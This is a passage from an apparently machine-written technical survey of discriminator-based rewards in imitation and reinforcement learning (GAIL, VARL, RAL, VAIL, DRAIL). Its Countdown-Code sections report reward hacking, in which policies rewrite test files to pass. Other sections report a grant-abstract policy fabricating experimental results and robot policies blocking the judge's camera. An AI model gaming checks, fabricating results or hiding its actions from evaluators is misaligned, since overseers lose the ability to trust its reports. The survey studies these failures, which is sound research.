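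The expert data were 4,000 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already fine-tuned on those answers. With a frozen discriminator, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert's average was 532. The likely cause is that D rose with length, as its fitted coefficients show. By the end, the frozen discriminator scored a real expert answer above a policy answer only about 8% of the time. Retraining the discriminator kept the policy's average length near 648 tokens.

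Wiliński and colleagues then repeated the comparison without the length feature. The table shows how often a Gemini model preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the original Qwen model, excluding ties.

| Starting policy | Length included, frozen | Length included, retrained | Length removed, frozen | Length removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
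| Fine-tuned model | 58.1% | 85.8% | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone reached 79.0%, so the frozen discriminator with access to length made the fine-tuned policy much worse. Either removing length or retraining the discriminator fixed this. With length removed, retraining added only about a point, which is within the margin of error.

This qualifies the case for retraining, because a live discriminator is partly responding to shortcuts that a developer could have removed beforehand. Removing them is easy with eight known features, but nobody can list the shortcuts in raw text in advance. The evidence also comes from only one evaluator, and the margins of error don't cover variation between training runs.

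### Good samples with bad labels

The labels also push a discriminator toward shortcuts. Every policy sample is labeled negative, even if it is as good as the expert's. Early in training, these labels mostly match the quality of the samples. Later, many of the policy's attempts succeed, and the discriminator can score them low only by using features unrelated to success.

Żołna and colleagues partly avoided this by ending the policy's episodes early. An episode stopped if D stayed above its median for the episode for ten steps in a row, so successful behaviour remained rare among the negatives. They used this rule for both TRAIL and the version of GAIL they compared it with.

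*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) changes the labels instead. It treats the expert's samples as successes and the policy's as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. D then estimates the probability that a sample is a success.

Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. With labelled failures, the loss would be

η · [average of −log D over successes] + (1 − η) · [average of −log(1 − D) over failures]

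Nobody has labelled the failures, but their contribution can be worked out. The mixture's average is η times the successes' average plus (1 − η) times the failures' average. If the expert's samples represent successes in general, subtracting η times the expert's average from the mixture's average leaves the failures' part. The corrected loss is therefore

η · [average of −log D over expert samples] + max(0, [average of −log(1 − D) over policy samples] − η · [average of −log(1 − D) over expert samples])

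The floor is zero because the true average of −log(1 − D) can't be negative. A flexible network can drive the estimate below zero by memorising the expert's samples. Xu and Denil let the estimate fall slightly below zero. If it falls further, they reverse that part of the update, which raises D on policy samples and lowers it on expert samples.

Suppose half of the policy's samples are successes and η is 0.5. One discriminator scores samples by quality, giving 0.9 to all successes, whoever produced them, and 0.1 to failures. Another uses a shortcut to identify the source, giving 0.9 to expert samples and 0.1 to all policy samples. The ordinary loss gives expert and policy samples a weight of one half each.

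| Discriminator | Ordinary loss | Estimated failure part | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges quality | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Judges source | 0.11 | −1.05, raised to 0 | 0.05 |

Judging the source has a large advantage of 0.55 under the ordinary loss, and the correction shrinks it to 0.05. The value of −1.05 triggers the reversed update, which pushes the discriminator away from separating the sources so completely.

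Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated walker and two robot-arm tasks, using a discriminator that worked from images. All versions came close to the expert on the walker. In lifting an object, GAIL without random image changes failed from the start, while the corrected version came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL with those changes. In stacking blocks, the corrected version beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance. During the lifting runs, GAIL's discriminator increasingly rejected expert demonstrations it had not trained on, while the corrected discriminator accepted them throughout.

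The main difficulty is choosing η. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The discriminator classified everything as a failure at lower values and as a success at higher ones. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the right value should also rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same correction and also fixes η at 0.5.

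The correction also does less in theory than its motivation suggests. Where the policy's probability P is greater than ηE, the loss without its floor is minimized at D = ηE / P. This is still a density ratio, so with unlimited data a perfect shortcut would drive D to zero on every policy sample. In practice the gains probably come from the floor, which removes the incentive to separate the two groups perfectly. Xu and Denil note that the loss encourages the network to count some share of the policy's samples as successes but doesn't specify which ones.

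*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies the labelling idea to language models. It treats a teacher's answer as the only positive example and the small model's answers as unlabelled. The small model then ranks its own answers, using the teacher's answer as a reference, so there is no separate discriminator.

### What VARL shows its discriminator

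VARL, the method by Damani and colleagues that multiplies a verifier's result by D, restricts the discriminator's input with a feature map. This is a function φ that turns an answer into the features the discriminator should compare. An ideal discriminator then reports how often the expert and the policy produce those features, and any two answers with the same features get the same D. Damani and colleagues chose a different map for each of their three tasks:

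| Task | Expert data | Verifier | Input to the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Human fixes | Unit tests | The corrected program, without the reasoning before it |
| Writing stories | Human stories from Reddit | A Gemini model that compares the story with a human one | A five-part summary of the story |
| Countdown-Code | Answers by OpenAI's o4-mini | A test file that the policy can edit | The returned files, without the reasoning |

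For bug fixing, the map removes the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer. The human fixes come without written reasoning, so a discriminator that received the policy's reasoning could use this obvious shortcut to separate the two groups perfectly without learning anything about the code.

The discriminator trains only on policy answers that pass the verifier, because D has no effect on the reward of answers that fail. This also makes the labelling problem less serious than in robotics, because the verifier determines which answers succeed and the discriminator only has to measure how closely a successful answer resembles a human one.

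In bug fixing, a policy trained on the verifier alone was about as accurate as VARL's, but it rewrote whole programs despite instructions in its prompt not to.

Story writing shows more clearly why the map matters. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 25,000 human stories as expert data. Damani and colleagues measured quality by how often GPT-5.5 preferred a story to a human-written one. VARL raised this rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. GPT-5.5 also classed about 30% of the verifier-only stories as overwritten. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix of tones and styles.

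When the discriminator was given the full text, it relied heavily on story length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier and the verifier's reward was higher when the discriminator was given summaries instead.

The summaries still give some indication of length, because the summariser's prompt calls for a comment on whether the story is concise or repetitive. The prompt also calls for an assessment of coherence, originality and emotional impact, so the discriminator receives another model's evaluation of the story along with the plot. The same Gemini model wrote the summaries and served as the verifier, so a blind spot in that model could affect both halves of the reward.

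### Countdown-Code

VARL's most striking result comes from a test of reward hacking. In the task, introduced in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can pass either by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The training reward comes from the returned test, while checking the solution against the original puzzle gives an exact measure of true success.

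Khalifa and colleagues found that very little bad data can be enough to start the hacking. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 answers by o4-mini, of which 1.2% were hacks. The models hardly hacked after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate above 96% in two of the larger ones. One Llama model stayed near zero, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack in about 60% of cases without any fine-tuning.

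Damani and colleagues used the same Qwen model with a higher share of hacked demonstrations, 10%. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell to a final rate of 1%.

They compared this with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on the verifier alone, run without a KL penalty and with the penalty at two strengths. The penalty is a common safeguard that discourages the policy from moving its word probabilities away from those of a reference model. Hacking stayed above 96% in all three runs. They attribute this to the penalty working word by word, since a hacked answer can share most of its words with an honest one.

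Multiplying the two scores, rather than adding them, was important here. Suppose the discriminator gives hacked answers a D of 0.05 and honest ones 0.5. If the reward were the sum, a hack would earn 1.05, a correct solution 1.5, and an honest but wrong attempt only 0.5. The policy would then gain by hacking hard puzzles that it was unlikely to solve. With the product, the hack earns 0.05, the correct solution 0.5, and the wrong attempt 0. Damani and colleagues tried both versions and found that the product did much better on Countdown-Code, but the choice made little difference on bug fixing.

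Even with the product, a hack earns slightly more (0.05) than an honest failure, so the policy must solve some puzzles before the reward clearly favours honesty. Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which would turn this small gap into a strong preference for hacking in any group without a correct answer.

The 1% hack rate is surprising because the demonstrations themselves contain hacks. An ideal discriminator that can tell only whether an answer is a hack would push the policy toward the expert's hack rate of 10%. If the policy hacks 96% of the time, D is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.96), or 0.09, for a hack and 0.96 for an honest answer, so the reward strongly favours honesty. But if the policy hacks only 1% of the time, D is 0.91 for a hack and 0.48 for an honest answer, so the reward favours more hacking.

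VARL therefore did better than the theory guarantees, possibly because its discriminator also trained on stored samples from earlier in the run, including the burst of hacking around step 30. A longer run might have drifted back toward 10%. Damani and colleagues say that VARL won't always prevent hacking but can provide pressure against it when the demonstrations contain desirable behaviour.

The paper also reports that careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. The method needs both a verifier and a moderate number of demonstrations, and the paper does not test it with few demonstrations. The choice of feature map also strongly affects what the policy learns to match.

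### The cost of hiding a feature

Hiding a feature from the discriminator sometimes does little harm. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators that received only states did almost as well as those that also received actions. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, ignoring the expert's actions even helped.

But a discriminator can't reward a quality missing from its input. In two of VARL's tasks, the discriminator never receives the reasoning, so nothing in the reward favours reasoning that is clear or honest. In the third, a story's prose affects the reward only as far as a short summary describes it. PARED's discriminator would give the same reward to a graceful answer and a clumsy one if their scores, topics and lengths matched.

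Choosing the features also brings back some of the work that imitation was supposed to save, because a developer has to decide which properties of the demonstrations matter. Damani and colleagues reply that the developer can now do this by writing a prompt for a summariser, which is easier than programming each feature by hand. That is true, but a prompt can leave out an important quality as easily as a hand-programmed set of features can.

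Other parts of the reward can make such an omission worse. If a verifier or evaluator gives higher scores for something the discriminator can't detect, the policy can increase it without limit and without lowering D. The safest features to hide are therefore those that affect neither quality nor the verifier's or evaluator's score. Length is often unsafe to hide because many language-model evaluators give longer answers higher scores.

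Xu and Denil recorded how policies behave when the judge's camera images miss part of the scene. They trained reward models on labelled images and used those models to train policies. In the lifting task, the policy kept earning high rewards after it had dropped the object, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, the policy learned to block the camera's view of all the objects.

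## Choosing the judge's size and smoothness

A discriminator with enough capacity can separate the expert's samples from the policy's without a shortcut, by memorising the expert's samples and rejecting everything else. It then overfits, scoring the expert samples it trained on well above other samples from the same expert. The usual measure of overfitting is the gap between the discriminator's performance on training samples and on held-out ones (*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2019).

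An overfitted discriminator gives the policy little guidance because the policy almost never reproduces an expert sample exactly. Suppose states are positions on a line, with the expert's only sample at 0 and the policy's samples at 3 and 4. A discriminator that memorises these samples might learn a logit of 10 at 0 and −10 everywhere else. Under GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), positions 3 and 4 both earn 0.00005, so the reward doesn't reflect that 3 is closer to the expert. Suppose instead that the logit can change by at most one per unit of distance. The discriminator might then learn a logit of 1.75 − x, which still classifies all three samples correctly. Position 3 now earns 0.25 and position 4 earns 0.10, so moving toward the expert raises the policy's reward.

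The symptom is different under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a judge that scores every policy answer near zero still produces advantages of normal size. But that judge was trained only to score the expert's answers above the policy's, not to rank the policy's answers against each other, so those advantages can be mostly noise.

### Why a restricted discriminator needs fewer samples

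The result that an ideal discriminator reveals the density ratio assumes unlimited samples. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) studied the finite case in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. Even if a policy matches the expert perfectly, an unrestricted classifier can separate a finite set of its samples from the expert's without error, because no two samples coincide in a continuous space. They prove that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a Gaussian and any finite sample from it is log 2, the largest possible value. With finite data and an unrestricted classifier, the distance that GAIL is supposed to reduce therefore does not indicate how good the policy is.

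Restricting the classifier to neural networks with p parameters fixes this. For any one network, the average score over m samples gets close to the true average as m grows. Networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so it is enough to check a finite set of representative networks, and the size of that set depends on p. For the measured distance to be within ε of the true one, it is enough to have

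m ≥ c · p · Δ² · log(L · L′ · p / ε) / ε²

samples from each side. Here c is a constant, Δ bounds the loss on a single sample, L limits how fast the scores change with the parameters, and L′ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. Doubling the parameters roughly doubles the samples needed, and halving ε roughly quadruples them.

The ratio p/ε² is more useful for showing how the need for expert data changes with p and ε than for estimating how much is needed. With 10,000 parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is a million, yet GAIL often works with a few hundred expert pairs.

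The same theorem implies that restricting the discriminator's size can make it miss a lack of diversity. A policy that memorised m expert samples and repeated them forever would look the same as the expert to every network in the class. Giving the discriminator more expert data doesn't help, because its capacity is the limit.

Several papers apply this reasoning to imitation. According to *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019), when demonstrations are limited, a more complex class of discriminators loosens the guarantee on how close the policy is to the expert. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise finds that GAIL generalises if the class of reward functions is properly controlled. At the other extreme, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) points out that if the class contains only constant functions,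 the measured distance is always zero, however bad the policy is.

### Limiting how sharply the score can change

Most remedies leave the network's size alone and make its output smoother. A function is k-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than k times the distance between two inputs. The gradient penalty encourages this by adding a term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · average of (‖∇D‖ − k)²

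where ∇D is the slope of D with respect to the state and action, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and k is usually one. The average typically runs over random points on the lines between expert and policy samples. Spectral normalisation instead divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch any input, so that no layer's weights can magnify a difference.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why smoothness can matter so much in control. Off-policy algorithms need less interaction with the environment because they reuse stored samples, but they rely on a critic that learns partly from its own predictions. A narrow peak in the reward around an expert sample becomes a narrow peak in the critic, and the policy overfits to it. In their off-policy experiments, agents without a gradient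 penalty collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation and noisy labels helped a little, while the penalty alone brought the agents close to the expert's performance.

On-policy training adds up the rewards of a whole episode, which dilutes single spikes, and the agents trained this way reached peak performance without the penalty. The penalty slowed learning on Ant and HalfCheetah, although it helped on Humanoid. GRPO also has no critic, so language-model loops that use it should be less exposed to this chain of errors.

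### Limiting information

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) restricts how much the discriminator can learn about each sample. In its method, VAIL, an encoder turns each state into a Gaussian distribution over 128 numbers, and the discriminator classifies a random draw from that distribution. The draw identifies the state precisely when the distributions are narrow and far apart, but carries little information about it when they are wide and overlapping.

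VAIL caps the average divergence of these distributions from a standard Gaussian. This average is an upper bound on the information that passes through the encoder. Perfectly separating two equally common classes takes one bit, so a cap below one bit forces the discriminator to make mistakes. VAIL enforces the cap with a penalty whose weight, β, increases when the average divergence exceeds the cap and decreases otherwise. It computes the reward from the mean of each distribution, without the noise.

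In the main experiment, a simulated humanoid learned to copy one motion-capture clip (about 100 samples) per skill. The table gives the average joint rotation error in radians, so lower is better.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, noise on the inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
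| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL, gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck helped greatly on the acrobatic skills but very little on running, which plain GAIL already did well. Each result averages only three runs. Fixed noise was less reliable, and Peng and colleagues suggest that the network can learn features large enough to make the noise negligible. When the demonstration was a video instead of motion-capture data, only VAIL learned to run.

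They also tried fixed values of β. With a very small value, VAIL behaved like GAIL. With a large one, the policy learned faster at first but ended up worse, as the theory would predict for a discriminator that can no longer detect the remaining differences.

### Using a diffusion model as the discriminator

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned one into a discriminator called DRAIL. It adds random noise to a state-action pair and asks the model to predict that noise twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "policy". If the error with the expert label is smaller, the pair probably came from the expert:

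D = sigmoid(error with policy label − error with expert label)

The model trains on the ordinary two-class objective, and scoring a pair takes two predictions instead of a full run of the diffusion process.

DRAIL's advantage was clearest with little expert data. Lai and colleagues cut the expert data for a task in which a robot arm pushes a block from about 20,000 state-action pairs to 2,000. DRAIL still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the other adversarial methods, including GAIL with a gradient penalty, fell below 50%. On a walking task, DRAIL kept most of its performance with a single demonstration.

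In a toy task where the expert's actions followed a broken sine wave, GAIL's discriminator gave useful scores only in a narrow region around the demonstrations, while DRAIL's scores fell gradually with distance from the wave. DRAIL's smoother scores may be partly due to noise, which blurs nearby inputs together before the model scores them, much as in VAIL, but Lai and colleagues did not test this separately.

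### What half a million agents showed

Papers that introduce a regulariser usually compare it with rivals under one set of training choices. Orsini and colleagues built a program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including four reinforcement-learning algorithms and seven discriminator regularisers, and varied nearly all of them together on ten tasks in simulated walking and hand manipulation. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept.

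They first trained over 120,000 agents with 57 choices set at random, dropped the options that were clearly bad, and trained over 250,000 more with 43 choices. Further experiments brought the total above 500,000 agents. For each option, they report the 95th percentile of the scores, which is about the score to expect from the best of 13 random configurations. The score averages performance over all of training, so it favours options that help agents learn quickly.

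Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Dropout and weight decay are standard methods, but were not previously associated with adversarial imitation. On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant), a well-tuned discriminator needed no explicit regulariser.

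This contradicts the claim by Blondé and colleagues that a gradient penalty is necessary off-policy. The discriminator's learning rate may explain the disagreement. Without a regulariser inside the network, the best rate was 0.000001, at least a hundred times lower than the policy's best rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning itself acts as a regulariser. Someone who holds the rate at a higher value and then removes the penalty would conclude that the penalty is essential.

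Discriminators with a single hidden layer did best on every task. When the demonstrations came from trained policies, the layer's width mattered little unless it was very small.

With human demonstrations, narrower layers, lower learning rates and stronger regularisation all did significantly better. The positive-unlabelled loss, which treats the policy's samples as a mixture of good and bad, was the best regulariser on both human tasks, although it was among the more delicate elsewhere. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator can overfit more easily to people's quirks than to those of trained policies.

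The human results come from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. People also chose when to stop, while the policy had to act for 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Still, a developer who wanted to imitate human writing and had only this evidence would choose a small, slow and heavily regularised judge.

### Language models that judge better when they are larger

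Bou and colleagues found the opposite with RAL, which uses a co-trained language model as the only source of reward. They kept the policy fixed and varied the judge's size.

The judge receives a prompt and a final answer, without the policy's reasoning, and outputs A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's reward, D, is the probability the judge assigns to A. GRPO updates the policy, with a KL penalty.

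An accuracy gate keeps the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy. Before each update, the program measures how accurately the judge classifies the current batch and adds the result to a running average. If the average is above a threshold, the judge skips the update while the policy keeps training. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, the judge trains anyway. The threshold was 90% for multiplication and 75% in most other experiments. Like VAIL's cap, the gate is meant to hold down the discriminator's accuracy, but it does this by pausing training instead of reducing the information the discriminator gets from its input.

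For three tasks, a program could check the answers, but Bou and colleagues used it only for evaluation. In the first, the policy multiplied two four-digit numbers. The second was a version of Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file, this time with no hacks in the expert data. In the third, the policy converted SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a molecular formula. All models came from the Qwen3 family. The table gives average reward for Countdown-Code and accuracy for the other two tasks, measured on 800 held-out problems.

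| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier as reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge of the policy's size | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| Larger judge | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) |

Larger judges gave better rewards on all three tasks. Their scores also tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely, even though no one told them which answers were right. On Countdown-Code, the smaller judges levelled off or got worse over time, while the 32-billion-parameter judge was still improving the policy after thousands of steps.

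The lead over the verifier on the first two tasks is too small to show that the judge did better. The margins of error are about 0.02, which is what 800 test problems alone would produce, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the verifier baselines and reported each method's best checkpoint on the evaluation set. It is safer to conclude that a large enough judge matched the verifier.

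On molecular formulas, the judge did clearly beat the verifier. A verifier scores every wrong answer the same, so a group with no correct answers gives the policy no learning signal, whereas a judge can score a wrong formula higher if it is closer to the right one. But fine-tuning on the reference answers beat both by a wide margin, with a small fraction of the effort. The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning first, which does not work for four-digit multiplication, but a model can evidently learn to count atoms that way. Fine-tuning is therefore worth trying before building an adversarial loop when reference answers are available.

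### Grant abstracts

The largest experiment had no verifier. The 32-billion-parameter policy received the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had to write the abstract. The expert data were about 20,000 real titles and abstracts. The judge was Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in its family. It also trained on stored answers from earlier in the run.

Bou and colleagues kept two copies of the judge. They trained one as usual and used the other, a running average of the first, to supply the reward. At each update, the reward copy moved only 0.5% of the way toward the training copy, so the policy's reward never changed suddenly.

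To evaluate the result, they showed people and five language models a real abstract beside a generated one and asked which was generated. The table gives the share of wrong choices, which would be about 0.50 for a perfect imitation.

| Source of the abstract | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Policy before RAL | at most 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | not tested |
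| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The human readers all had or were working toward a doctorate in a biomedical field. The untrained policy already fooled them 44% of the time, so most of RAL's lead over the frontier models with these readers existed before training. RAL's 55% has a margin of error of nine points, which leaves the improvement from training uncertain for human readers. The improvement is much clearer for the five language models. None of them took part in training, so it is unlikely that the policy had merely learned to exploit its own judge. No run used a smaller judge, so this experiment doesn't show how much the judge's size mattered.

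The study does show that rewarding likeness to an expert can reward fabrication. Real grant abstracts report preliminary findings, so the policy learned to report them too, although it was given only a title. One of its abstracts describes an experiment that never took place, in which a treatment for kidney injury outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice. All five models and most of the people took that abstract for the real one. Bou and colleagues propose giving actual results to both the policy and the judge, which would at least let the judge detect a mismatch between the abstract and the results.

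### Why size helped here

Going by parameter counts, the conflict with control research seems too large for a difference in data to explain. A control discriminator with 10,000 parameters and 11 thinned demonstrations has about 20 parameters for each expert pair. The 4-billion-parameter judge had 20,000 reference products, or 200,000 parameters for each. If the number of parameters determined overfitting, that judge should have overfitted far more.

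Pretraining is the most plausible explanation. A discriminator in a control task starts from random weights, so extra units give it more ways to fit the same few demonstrations but no extra knowledge of the task. A larger language model starts out better at arithmetic and chemistry, so it can learn to recognise wrong answers with a small change to its weights. Training at a low learning rate may never change those weights enough for it to memorise thousands of answers. In terms of the theory, the relevant class is the set of discriminators that training can reach, which may be much smaller than the full set with p parameters. This explanation is an inference, because Bou and colleagues compared only pretrained models, in which size and prior knowledge grow together. The natural test would be to train a large judge from random weights.

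The amount of data probably matters too. VAIL and DRAIL showed their largest advantages with very few demonstrations, and all of RAL's experiments used at least 5,000 references. A developer with 50 examples of good writing can't assume that a larger judge will help.

RAL's judges were also more constrained than their size suggests. The gate limited their training, and the answer formats offered few shortcuts. On Countdown-Code, the judge received only the puzzle, the policy's arithmetic expression and whether the policy had changed the test file. Bou and colleagues don't report results for a large judge without a gate, so their findings don't justify removing these constraints along with the size limit.

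Memorisation may even have been harmless on some tasks. A multiplication problem has one correct answer, and the judge sees the problem along with the answer. A judge that memorised all 20,000 reference products would be a perfect verifier on the training problems, and it could have done so because the policy worked through each problem about 19 times. The policy's high accuracy on new problems doesn't rule this out, since a policy can learn to multiply from an answer key as well as from a program. In robotics, by contrast, a memorised demonstration is only one of many good ways to do the task, so a judge that rejects everything else does harm.

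Countdown-Code is better evidence that large judges learn to check answers. Most of these puzzles have several solutions, and a judge that had memorised one would reject the others. The policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge still reached the verifier's level. The judge could tell the policy's solutions from the references better than chance throughout, so it had probably also learned something about which solutions the reference model tends to produce.

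Training length explains less. Training for more steps closed the remaining gap between the larger multiplication judges and the verifier, but it didn't stop the small judges from failing on Countdown-Code.

### Would a larger judge have fixed more bugs?

VARL's discriminator, a copy of the policy's starting model, did not improve accuracy on bug fixing when it was the only reward. The discriminator's size may well be the reason, since in RAL, using a much larger judge instead of one the policy's size raised the average reward on Countdown-Code by 0.16.

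Size can't be the whole explanation, because judges no larger than the policy worked fairly well for RAL. Training against one brought a small model to 86% on multiplication, and another beat the verifier on molecular formulas. The tasks differ in how hard errors are to detect compared with everything else that separates reference outputs from the policy's. A wrong product differs from the reference only in its digits. A failed bug fix can differ from a working one by a single character, while human and generated programs also differ in style and in how much of the code they change.

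A larger judge would presumably find more bugs, but it would also get better at recognising human style. Bou and colleagues did not include a bug-fixing task, so it is unclear which ability would improve faster.

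## Turning the judge's score into a reward

A discriminator gives each sample a value D, and the policy maximises a reward computed from D. GAIL uses −log(1 − D), VARL uses D itself, and other methods use log D or the logit of D. All four rise with D, so they rank any two samples the same way. They differ in sign and size, which matters when an algorithm adds rewards over many steps or multiplies them by another quantity.

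### What each mapping rewards

| Reward | Range | At D = 0.01 | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.99 | Associated divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | Below 0, no lower limit | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 | No standard name |
| −log(1 − D) | Above 0, no upper limit | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | Jensen–Shannon |
| Logit | No limit either way | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | Reverse KL |
| D | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Vincze–Le Cam |

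A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is lowest when they match. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) links the logit to the reverse KL divergence, the average of log(P / E) over the policy's samples. An ideal discriminator's logit is log(E / P), so raising its average over those samples lowers the divergence. AIRL, a successor to GAIL, uses the logit as its reward. Damani and colleagues link D to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. With an ideal discriminator, the average of D over the policy's samples is the sum of E · P / (E + P), which is largest when the policy matches the expert. Chirra and colleagues list log D under an unnamed divergence.

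The mappings differ in how well they separate samples with extreme scores. log D separates low-scoring samples well but barely separates high-scoring ones, and −log(1 − D) does the opposite. The logit separates samples at both ends, while D flattens out at both. Two papers describe GAIL's reward in conflicting ways because each description fits a different formula. Ghasemipour and colleagues write the reward as log D and conclude that it only discourages the policy from doing something more often than the expert. Chirra and colleagues write it as −log(1 − D) and conclude that it only encourages what the policy does too rarely.

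Deriving a reward from a divergence doesn't guarantee that a policy update will reduce that divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues also derive a reward, called FAIRL, for the forward KL divergence, which averages log(E / P) over the expert's samples. The reward is −logit · exp(logit), and its average under an ideal discriminator is minus the forward KL. But a policy update holds the discriminator fixed. In the two-action example, when the policy picks A half the time, FAIRL gives A −0.75 and B +0.37, which pushes the policy toward B even though the expert picks A 80% of the time. The four mappings in the table can't fail this way on a one-step task, because they always give a higher reward to the action with the higher density ratio.

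Experiments on FAIRL have given conflicting results. Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned both FAIRL and AIRL and found that FAIRL did about as well as AIRL on four simulated control tasks. Chirra and colleagues kept the training settings the same for every mapping and found that FAIRL did poorly on both of their test suites.

### When longer episodes earn more

In most control tasks, the policy collects a reward at every step until the episode ends, and nothing afterwards. Suppose an untrained discriminator outputs D = 0.5 for every input. If the reward is −log(1 − D), the policy gets 0.69 per step, for a total of 69.3 over a 100-step episode and 6.9 over a 10-step episode. It can therefore increase its total by prolonging the episode, whatever else it does. This is called survival bias. Using D as the reward has the same effect because D is always positive, and the totals are 50 and 5. With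 log D, the totals are −69.3 and −6.9, so the policy does better by ending the episode as soon as it can. With the logit, both totals are 0.

Survival bias can look like successful imitation. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 and trained a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the policy scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning without using any demonstrations. A decent score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything.

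Training the discriminator does not remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. An ideal discriminator trained on these two paths gives the following rewards under −log(1 − D), in natural logarithms:

| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of looping policy's moves | D | Reward |
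|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the looping path earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly assigns the backward move zero reward, but that move lets the policy collect the first reward again. The direct path would earn more only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

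This seems to contradict the proof that GAIL matches the expert's occupancy measure because the discriminator compares shares of moves, while the policy maximises total reward, which is larger for longer episodes. The two objectives agree if all episodes have the same length, which is one of the conditions under which Ghasemipour and colleagues derive their results.

### Scoring the end of the episode

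Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DAC, removes the difference in length by treating every episode as endless. When an episode stops, the policy enters an absorbing state, a state it can never leave. DAC marks this state with an extra number, which is 1 after the end and 0 before it, and sets the rest of the state to zero. It adds absorbing states to both the expert's and the policy's episodes, so the discriminator learns a score for them. The return from the last real step is then

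reward of last step + (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) · reward of absorbing state

With γ = 0.99, the sum in brackets is 99, so the end of an episode counts as much as 99 ordinary steps.

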